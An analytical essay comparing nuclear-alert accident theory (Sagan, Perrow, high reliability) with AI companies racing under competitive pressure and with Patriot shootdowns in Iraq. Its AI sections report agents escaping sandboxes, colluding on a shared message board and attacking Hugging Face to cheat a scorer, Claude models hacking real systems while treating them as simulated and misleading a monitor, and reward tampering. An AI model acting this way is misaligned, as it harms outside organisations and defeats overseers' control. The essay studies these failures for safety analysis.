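The risk also depends on who has to recognise the error. If a weapon had exploded on an American airfield in October 1962, Soviet commanders would have had little reason to think they were under attack. American commanders might have suspected sabotage or a Soviet missile, especially if the explosion had killed the witnesses and cut the telephone lines. If an F-102 escorting Maultsby's U-2 had fired a nuclear missile near Siberia, American officers might have understood the mistake at once, but they would have had to persuade Moscow that it was one. The argument that an accident would look like an accident is therefore strongest for accidents that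 happen on a state's own territory and leave someone alive to report them.

A leader's willingness to wait for an explanation may also depend on how cautious the leader already is. Leitenberg finds that superpower officials frequently proposed, planned or considered using nuclear weapons, contrary to the common belief that they seldom considered it outside a few well-known crises. William Kaufmann, a consultant to successive defense secretaries, dismissed talk of early nuclear use as "cocktail party conversation or sheer bluff", but Leitenberg points out that Kaufmann had written a detailed plan in 1960 for a pre-emptive nuclear attack on Soviet forces.

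Yet leaders rejected all of these proposals. This is evidence of restraint, but mostly in decisions that leaders could discuss for hours or days. It is weaker evidence of what a president would do with a few minutes to judge a warning.

### What high reliability theory explains

The dispute between the two schools became direct in 1994, when the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book. Perrow wrote that Sagan, in *Limits of Safety*, had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that he and his colleagues had never promised that good management could prevent all accidents. They had studied organisations with remarkably few failures and described how these worked. He and a colleague, Gene Rochlin, also replied separately to Perrow.

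The close calls of 1962 would count heavily against high reliability theory if it predicted almost no serious failures. But if, as La Porte argued, the theory only describes practices that make failures rarer, a run of close calls without a disaster is compatible with it. This more modest theory is less reassuring, because it leaves open how safe a well-run nuclear force would be. In his reply, Sagan argued that both schools needed to pay more attention to politics inside organisations, where groups with different interests decide how much safety is worth.

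La Porte's group had studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On the carriers, they found that sailors followed rank in quiet periods, but during intense flying the people with the most relevant skill made the decisions. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. If nuclear forces worked this way, they could operate at their best during an alert.

At Mount Hebo in Oregon, it did. A windstorm had wrecked most of the station's radars ten days before the alert. Without waiting for approval through the normal channels, the squadron moved its one working radar to another tower and rewired it. A replacement antenna for a second radar was flown in from Arizona. The crew got it onto a 30-foot tower in an hour and forty minutes, in fog so thick that they signalled to the crane operator with a flashlight. ADC called their methods unorthodox but approved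 them. Airmen at Malmstrom used the same kind of freedom to get around a launch safeguard, but the Mount Hebo crew had no such safeguard to bypass.

McMullen and colleagues also report that the division on the East Coast thought it had avoided major problems because training had made alerts and dispersals "almost routine". At Patrick Air Force Base in Florida, mechanics from Selfridge worked twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. They kept an average of 82 per cent of their aircraft ready to fly, a better rate than at their home base. Commanders planned to rotate the mechanics after the first week but found that nobody wanted to go home.

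The extra people and attention that an alert brings were not always an improvement, however.

- *Extra staff.* The East Coast division drafted airmen from other jobs as guards. Many had too little experience of security work and needed training.
- *Senior attention.* In California, units telephoned specialists at division headquarters directly instead of going through the command post. The command post had no record of these calls, so the next shift did not know what staff had already decided. A log and daily summaries later solved this.
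- *Cancelled exercises.* Stopping exercises removed one source of confusion, but it also cost people practice. Twelve men at Patrick lost their qualification to load nuclear weapons because the aircraft there did not carry any.
- *Cancelled inspections.* The Great Lakes division's inspector general cancelled all inspections and evaluations on 22 October and resumed them only in mid-November. This took away an outside check in the weeks when crews were using the least familiar airfields.

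Motivation faded too. At one radar station on the Pine Tree Line, crews worked long hours while hearing on the news that the crisis had cooled. An observer there wrote that the alert "soon lost its meaning". High reliability theorists consider a shared sense of purpose very important, and it was evidently strongest in the first weeks. Because coordination improved with time while fatigue and boredom grew, an alert may have different weaknesses in its first hours than in its second month.

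### What the commands learned

Organisations can also become safer by correcting their mistakes, and ADC began doing so before the alert was over. Duluth changed its klaxon system. In early November ADC set up a new procedure for reporting suspected sabotage, in which a sentry's report went to the base's central security control, then to the command post, and then up through the commands to ADC. An airman accidentally triggered the procedure by taking a short cut through a restricted area, and it worked well. On 1 December the air defence sector in Maine moved permanently under an American region for operations that did not include Canada, so the confusion over its commander could not recur in the same form.

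Some of the proposed remedies would have made the system more complex. The East Coast division asked for more dispersal airfields, which would make its fighters harder to destroy but also create more places where commands could interfere with each other. In December ADC's planners learned that SAC might use Siskiyou, the bare airfield in northern California where ADC planned to send fighters, to land its bombers after a strike. This time the planners knew about the possible conflict in advance.

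President Kennedy approved coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the October alert. The locks were therefore not a response to that alert, although they are often cited as a lesson of this period. They guard against unauthorised use and would not stop a bomb from exploding in a fire.

#### The explosion at Damascus

Safer weapon designs are better evidence of learning from accidents. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, describes an accident that helped bring them about. In September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, and fuel sprayed out.

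The local commander wanted to open the silo to let the vapour escape. Senior officers at SAC overruled him, fearing that an explosion would then throw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went in to find a way to stop the leak. When Livingston switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapour. The explosion fatally injured Livingston and threw the warhead through the closed lid. The warhead landed 200 yards away, but its high explosive did not detonate.

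According to Sagan, Damascus and other accidents led to several improvements. The Air Force gave up liquid-fuelled missiles. Designers adopted high explosives that are harder to set off by accident and fitted warheads with "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link blocks the arming current unless it receives a particular signal. A weak link fails early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before the strong link can fail.

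These changes matter during alerts because they work at every DEFCON. A commander can waive a rule about who may carry a bomb or where, but a weak link will still fail in a fire, whatever he orders. Better designs therefore protect against some of the accidents that relaxed rules make more likely. They don't prevent false warnings, or stop a pilot from deliberately firing because he believes war has begun.

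To make these improvements, engineers at Sandia, including Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, often had to overcome opposition from Air Force officials who feared that new safety devices would reduce readiness. The always/never dilemma arose at the design stage too.

#### Blame, secrecy and false confidence

Sagan thinks organisations learn poorly from accidents because an honest investigation may embarrass the people in charge. After the Damascus accident, the Air Force said nobody had ordered Livingston, the mechanic who died, to turn on the fan. Kennedy strongly disputed this. Blaming Livingston drew attention away from the missile's designers and the senior officers who had managed the emergency. The secretary of the Air Force told reporters that "accidents happen" and that the Titan was "perfectly safe".

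Secrecy makes this worse. If a command classifies its accidents, other organisations cannot learn from them, and outsiders cannot check whether the command has learned from them. In 1991, thirty years after the crash at Goldsboro, SAC was still describing its early airborne alert as free of incidents.

Success can also make people less careful. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The crew flew them to Louisiana believing they were conventional weapons, so in an emergency they would not have followed nuclear procedures. The bomber spent more than 24 hours on the ground at the two bases without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Several people could have checked the missiles, but each assumed that someone else would. According to The American Scholar, Sagan calls this pattern "the problem of redundancy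 problem", in which extra checks add complexity and encourage false confidence.

Damascus and Minot are strong evidence for Perrow's general theory but not for the claim that raising the alert level makes accidents more likely, because both happened on ordinary days. The Titan missile at Damascus stayed fuelled and armed all year round, and the mistake at Minot came partly from inattention, which a crisis might have reduced. A critic could fairly conclude that long periods of routine are more dangerous than Sagan's focus on crises suggests.

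### How much was luck?

Also in 1994, the political scientist Bradley Thayer reviewed books by Blair, Feaver and Sagan in the journal *Security Studies*. He thought the books overstated the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war, and all three men replied. Blair called Sagan's book "by far the most carefully researched" study of nuclear weapons safety. The disagreement was more about how near the close calls came to disaster than about whether they had happened.

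It may seem obvious that a long list of close calls means great danger, or else that it means excellent safeguards. Simple arithmetic suggests that the length of the list tells us very little. Suppose that a force has *N* near misses in *T* years and that a final safeguard stops them all. Near misses then happen at a rate of *N*/*T* a year. If we know nothing else about the safeguard, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it fails next time at 1/(*N* + 2). The expected rate of disasters is

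*N*/*T* × 1/(*N* + 2)

Ten near misses in 40 years would imply about one disaster every 48 years, while a thousand would imply about one every 40 years. More near misses mean more opportunities for disaster but also more evidence that the safeguard works, and the two effects almost cancel out.

Laplace's rule is crude and gives high estimates because it treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, when we usually know more than that. At Palomares and Thule, the high explosive in six hydrogen bombs detonated without a nuclear explosion. Using only that count, the rule gives a one in eight chance of a nuclear explosion in the next such detonation, but engineers had good physical reasons to expect a far lower figure. The most important question is therefore why each near miss ended safely.

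| Event | What prevented something worse | Had anyone planned it? |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings of 1979 and 1980 | Officers checked other sensors | Yes |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | One switch stayed on "safe" | Yes, but most of the other arming steps had taken place |
| Palomares and Thule | The explosive went off unevenly | Yes |
| Volk Field, in Sagan's version | An officer telephoned, then drove onto the runway | Partly, because he improvised |
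| Moorestown, 1962 | Nobody acted before the predicted impact | Unclear |
| Maultsby's flight, 1962 | Soviet fighters did not reach him | No |
| The Thule bomber and the radar | It crashed seven and a half miles away | No |

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous. Looking back, people tend to credit good management for outcomes that also depended on luck. The last two rows of the table support this argument, since no American safeguard decided where the Thule bomber came down or whether Soviet pilots caught Maultsby.

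The table cannot show how large a part luck usually played, because it lists events that became famous for being alarming, while officers dealt with hundreds of other false alarms by routine. The Volk Field case also shows how hard it can be to decide whether a rescue was due to luck or training. Sagan can say that no plan called for a car on the runway. A high reliability theorist can reply that the Air Force trained its officers to check a doubtful order and act quickly, and that this officer did both.

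### What would have counted against Sagan?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too vaguely, and that Perrow's theory explained only a small share of accidents. High reliability theory is as hard to refute as Perrow's, because anyone can say after a disaster that the organisation was not highly reliable.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues criticised both schools in 2009 for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable. For example, crews on alert who always take off within five minutes are highly reliable, but if the warning is false, their speed leaves less time to stop them.

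Sagan's thesis about alerts is easier to test, because each of its three claims could have failed.

Alerts tighten coupling when raising readiness uses up time or slack. This happened to the people who maintained and flew the aircraft, but only sometimes to the commanders who had to judge a warning, because bombers that could take off sooner could give them more time to check it.

The claim that alerts loosen safeguards has the best support, because some peacetime safety rules lapsed at a set DEFCON level and commanders waived others in writing. But commanders also added protection, such as the locked silo lids at Malmstrom. Sagan's evidence therefore shows that particular safeguards weakened, but not that total protection always fell.

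Most of what went wrong in October 1962 could have happened in the same way in peacetime. Of the four aircraft accidents, only the one at Hulman clearly depended on the dispersal. But the false report from Moorestown depended on a radar watch that existed only because of the crisis, and one clear case is enough to show that alerts can create new kinds of failure.

One case cannot show how much alerts add to the risk. Researchers would need to compare mistakes per weapon handled, or false alarms per day, in the months before and during an alert, with equally careful records for both periods. ADC's northwestern division made this kind of comparison for missed interceptions. If one for nuclear handling showed no rise in errors, the third claim would still be true of Moorestown, but alerts would be a less serious source of weapon accidents than Sagan feared.

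## AI companies under competitive pressure

AI companies have no DEFCON scale, but a rival's new product can make them hurry. Sagan's claims about alerts suggest a way to test whether hurrying is dangerous. If competition affects an AI company as an alert affected SAC, then when pressure rises, the company should have less time for checks and should waive safeguards it normally keeps. Some of its failures should also include at least one step that could not have happened without conditions the pressure created. An accident alone would not show that competition contributed to it, because AI systems also fail when nobody is in a hurry.

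### Code reds

The AI industry's closest equivalent to an alert order is a "code red", in which a chief executive declares an emergency and moves staff to one task. Google's Sundar Pichai declared one in December 2022, soon after OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT and put Google's search business at risk. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, Google moved staff from several departments to develop and release AI products.

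A New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald describes Google's plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a chatbot version of its search engine but set "a lower bar" for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hateful or false output rather than prevent them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. At Meta, some of the pressure to move faster came from employees, who wrote memos urging quicker approval of AI products.

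Google's plans fit the claims about time and safeguards, but a plan to shorten reviews does not show that reviewers missed anything. The stakes were also far lower than at Strategic Air Command. A chatbot that insults a user does limited harm, so a company can reasonably accept a higher risk of that than an air force can accept of an accident with a hydrogen bomb.

OpenAI had its own code red three years later, after Google's Gemini 3 model did well in public rankings. On 1 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Sun (2025) relays a report in The Verge that OpenAI had brought forward the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th. Some staff apparently wanted more time to develop it, according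 to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

OpenAI disputed that the code red had set the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, told reporters that the company had worked on the model for many months. She also said that OpenAI released models only when confident that staff had followed its safety protocols. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before Altman's memo. These trials make it unlikely that OpenAI rushed the whole model out in ten days, although they were not safety tests.

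Like a nuclear alert, a code red concentrates people on one aim and uses up slack elsewhere. But a DEFCON change also triggered plans written years earlier, including the end of certain safety rules. Altman's memo instead delayed other work, including work on autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents caused OpenAI's worst known accident seven months after the memo, when the code red was probably long over. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI expected to end it in January.

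### Less time for testing

The evidence about everyday practice is stronger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to safety-test new models from months to days. The following year, Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that OpenAI had "significantly sped up" its vetting of new models as competition grew. The company often ran several tests at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with.

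Testing can be faster without being worse, because computers can run many tests in parallel and automated graders can mark the results. The main limit on speed is how quickly people can decide what an odd result means. In the time-window formula, *T* shrinks while *m*, the average time a person needs for a check, stays the same or grows with the amount of data.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a September 2026 New York Times report that says two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards.

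Here a release date was put ahead of a safety concern in writing, which is close to what Sagan would predict. But if OpenAI always neglects security, this case is not evidence about the effect of pressure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives some support to the possibility that the neglect is habitual. It says outside researchers found flaws that exposed employees' messages and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first dismissed them.

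#### Rules that bend if a rival moves first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for assessing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and what protection it then needs. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune reported that the same version dropped a model's ability to manipulate people from the list of dangers to assess before release.

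ADC's ban on flying with certain nuclear missiles worked similarly, since it ended at DEFCON 3. In both cases, planners wrote the exception in advance, and an event outside their control could make it available. OpenAI's clause has more conditions, and someone must decide to use it. But a rival's conduct is a worse trigger than a DEFCON level in one respect, because if several companies had such clauses, one company's relaxation could permit another's, much as one country's alert can prompt another's.

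The clause is a permission, so it would count as a waived safeguard only if OpenAI used it. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The framework led the company to pause any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising the framework, and the revision could tighten or remove the competitor clause.

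The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), so the report is weak evidence that a safeguard was lost.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents used a shared service for installing software as a message board and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

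The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of their discussion concerned those 198. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, security staff opened an investigation and had the service rebuilt, but the people leading that response did not know what the May observations meant. Testing resumed before anyone understood how far the agents had got, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI found the intrusion only after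 an alert on 19 July.

NORAD's false warning of June 1980 also recurred within days. NORAD had to keep watching for missiles while engineers looked for the fault, whereas OpenAI could have left its test switched off.

#### Did haste play a part?

OpenAI can monitor an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but was not doing so during this test. It found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test also lacked the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products. ChatGPT's usual set-up could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

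Some of this would have happened even without competitors, because testers deliberately remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, which any company would want to know. Competitive pressure more plausibly explains the missing monitors, because the two employees had complained about exactly that kind of gap. OpenAI says it had monitored the work it thought riskiest, so the gap may have been an honest misjudgement. It is unclear from the passage Marcus quotes whether the emails concerned this test.

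Other reports blame competition more directly. OODA Loop summarises a report in which more than half a dozen people linked the incident to aggressive training methods that OpenAI used to compete with Anthropic. Some said that colleagues had warned of a breakaway hack. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's decisions make sense only if the company had fallen behind. METR's investigation cannot settle whether competition was to blame, because it did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had handled them.

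The break-in shows that staff skipped checks and restarted too soon. According to credible testimony, a release schedule discouraged better monitoring, but no record published so far connects that schedule to the missing monitors on this test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

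In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. A third model stopped when it detected that its surroundings were real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was making tasks for reinforcement learning faster than its staff could vet them. In reinforcement learning, which is one part of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere. In April Anthropic froze changes for about a month, and it flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks for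 problems.

To test the effects of flawed training tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did Anthropic's public models. This is the best evidence of a mechanism by which hasty development could cause an accident, although the experiment used deliberately flawed tasks and shows only the effect of training on many of them.

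| Step from competition to accident | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rivalry makes Anthropic produce training tasks faster | Not documented; a company might expand this quickly without rivals |
| Staff cannot vet the tasks in time | Documented for spring 2026 |
| Flawed tasks remain in training | Documented; human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings |
| Models learn to take harmful shortcuts | Shown in the experiment, suspected for the models in the incidents |
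| A testing partner leaves the internet connected | Documented, with no known link to haste |

Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the incidents but has not identified a single root cause. One of the four incidents took place in January, before the strain that Anthropic describes in the spring. The open connection could also have occurred in a quiet month. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence that competition had an effect than the emails at OpenAI are, even though Anthropic better documents the shortage of time for checking.

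#### Mistaking the real for the simulated

In October 1962 the radar operators at Moorestown confused a simulated launch with a real object and reported an attack. An error like that may lead officers to defend against an attack that isn't happening. The Claude models made the reverse mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise, which removes an agent's reason to hold back.

ADC's crews had no wish to see an attack, whereas the models had a reason to keep concluding that the system was simulated, because that conclusion let them continue the task. Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. When there were clearer signs that the system was real, the model's output more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were given single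 pieces of the same evidence, without the preceding work, were much more likely to identify the system as real.

The false belief could also defeat a second safeguard. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the system was simulated. This is a common-cause failure, a risk also present at Malmstrom, where two sets of launch equipment were in one room. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

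In 1962 ADC suspended its exercises to prevent confusion. Anthropic likewise paused hacking tests with outside partners until the partners had adopted new precautions, such as checking before each test that the environment was isolated and telling a model what it must not do instead of what it cannot do. As with the exercises, pausing the tests has a drawback, because the company learns less about what its models can do.

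### Normal accident theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. The Hugging Face incident fits Perrow's theory well. Perrow warned about parts that serve several functions, and the agents turned a service for installing software into a message board and a route to the internet. Engineers had approved the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about.

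Agents in perfect isolation form no pairs. Once 1,200 of them could read the same board, the formula for pairs of units gave 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. METR found agents assigning work to one another and running experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk. A test of one agent would not have revealed this, just as separate drills by SAC and ADC could not reveal that both planned to use the same airfields.

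The coupling was also tight, because the agents worked around the clock at the speed of software. One agent hesitated to run forbidden code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted permission with a six-minute deadline. People did not know this exchange was happening and could not have joined it in time.

Perrow's theory fits less well in one way, because it concerns accidents where several parts fail and nobody intends harm. Some agents recognised that they were attacking another company without permission and continued, while others refused to take part. An organisation can respond by changing how it trains its agents, as well as by separating them or slowing them down. High reliability theorists could also point out that the monitors would have worked if OpenAI had switched them on.

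### Why rivals might trade safety for speed

Competition can reward careless companies even if every manager wants to be careful. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says the "fundamental dilemma" is that companies have little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models the problem mathematically.

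Suppose two teams race to build a powerful AI system, and only the first to finish matters. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster. Full safety slows a team by one unit, and the leading team is *Δ* units ahead. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much the teams mind losing.

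If the leader would win with safety *s*, the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from losing. It would rather win with any safety level above that, so it is willing to cut its own safety to *se* below the leader's. The cut makes it faster by the same amount. The leader stays in front only if *se* is no larger than *Δ*, and the safest level it can afford is

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. Suppose the lead is 0.2. If the teams regard losing as no better than a disaster, *e* is 1 and the chance of avoiding disaster is only 20 per cent. If they mind losing half as much, it rises to 40 per cent. A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind.

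The three researchers were also surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that can see a rival just behind it has a definite reason to cut back on safety. Public rankings provide this knowledge, and Gemini 3's place at the top of them helped prompt OpenAI's code red.

In the model, disasters happen only after a team has won, and they hurt everyone equally. But the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing and slowed OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A company that expects such delays has a selfish reason to be careful, which the model leaves out.

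But care also takes time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Yet Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and it wants the industry to agree on a pace that outsiders can verify. The model supports that idea, because slowing both teams would leave the lead unchanged.

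### How AI companies differ from forces on alert

Sagan could compare SAC at DEFCON 4 with SAC at DEFCON 2. AI companies have had no comparable period of calm since at least late 2022. Competition is more like SAC's airborne alert, which made high readiness routine for years. A code red raises the pressure further for a few weeks, but no company has published how many checks its staff skipped before, during and after one.

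AI technology also changes while the pressure rises, whereas SAC's bombs stayed the same when an alert began. OpenAI's models became much better at finding software flaws between the code red of December 2025 and the break-in of July 2026. The same sandbox and monitoring gaps might have been harmless a year earlier. A rise in accidents could therefore come from greater ability, haste, or both.

More capable models do not always behave worse. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The improvement suggests that a company can learn quickly from its accidents, although the newer models said they believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

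Deadlines can also improve safety. For a nuclear commander, an unfinished check creates pressure to act. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are instead expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a dangerous agent should run for at most about an hour after it is detected, though that is still a long time for software.

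AI companies can also stand down without exposing themselves to attack, which a bomber force cannot do. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, months before it knew of the incidents. Its rivals might have gained customers in that time, but they could not have quickly destroyed the company. This difference makes the kind of ratchet Bracken feared less likely.

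Developers can undo some mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic saw a model learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Nobody could reverse the release of plutonium at Palomares that way. But a company can restore only what it controls. Restoring an earlier copy of Mythos 5 would not have removed its package from the fifteen systems that had installed it.

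## Military AI under wartime pressure

Sagan's three claims are easier to test on armed forces than on AI companies, because armed forces change a weapon's readiness by formal order and usually investigate when it kills the wrong people. The best-documented case of such an order for a highly automated weapon is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 less than two weeks apart, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's software was far simpler than today's AI models, but its crews, like people using those models, had to judge when to trust it.

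### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise every shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, commanders could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but it changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each interception.

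In 2003 the Patriot batteries were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

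#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Patriot crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

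Two identification codes should have protected the Tornado. The encrypted one, Mode 4, failed on board, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the missile battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. The lack of equipment also left the crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them. One late shipment may have caused both problems, which would make this a common-cause failure. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado, though, since a power fault could have disabled both modes.

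US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes of the shootdown. It also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

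#### The F/A-18

The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy battery and fired on it, but nobody died.

Commanders now wanted a second check before any Patriot launch. According to Hawley, they ordered the launchers onto standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

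Central Command published a different version, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command gave no details.

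In both accounts, the command centre gave an order because it believed a missile was coming, but they differ on whether the order was to prepare or to fire. Hawley's team had read the Army's inquiry reports and interviewed Patriot specialists, which favours his version. But he published it fourteen years after the event, and his earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), describes the jet itself as misclassified, as Central Command did.

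#### What the change in readiness contributed

| Cause | Did it exist before the war? |
|---|---|
| Tornado: criteria too broad | Yes, in the software |
| Tornado: identification system failed | It could have failed on any flight |
| Tornado: crews trained to trust the computer | Yes |
| Tornado: communications equipment missing | No, the battery was in action before it arrived |
| F/A-18: false missile track | Unclear; an unusual arrangement of radars in the field may have caused the interference |
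| F/A-18: launchers on standby in automatic mode | No, commanders introduced this after the first shootdown |
| F/A-18: order to ready the launchers | No, but only Hawley's version includes it |

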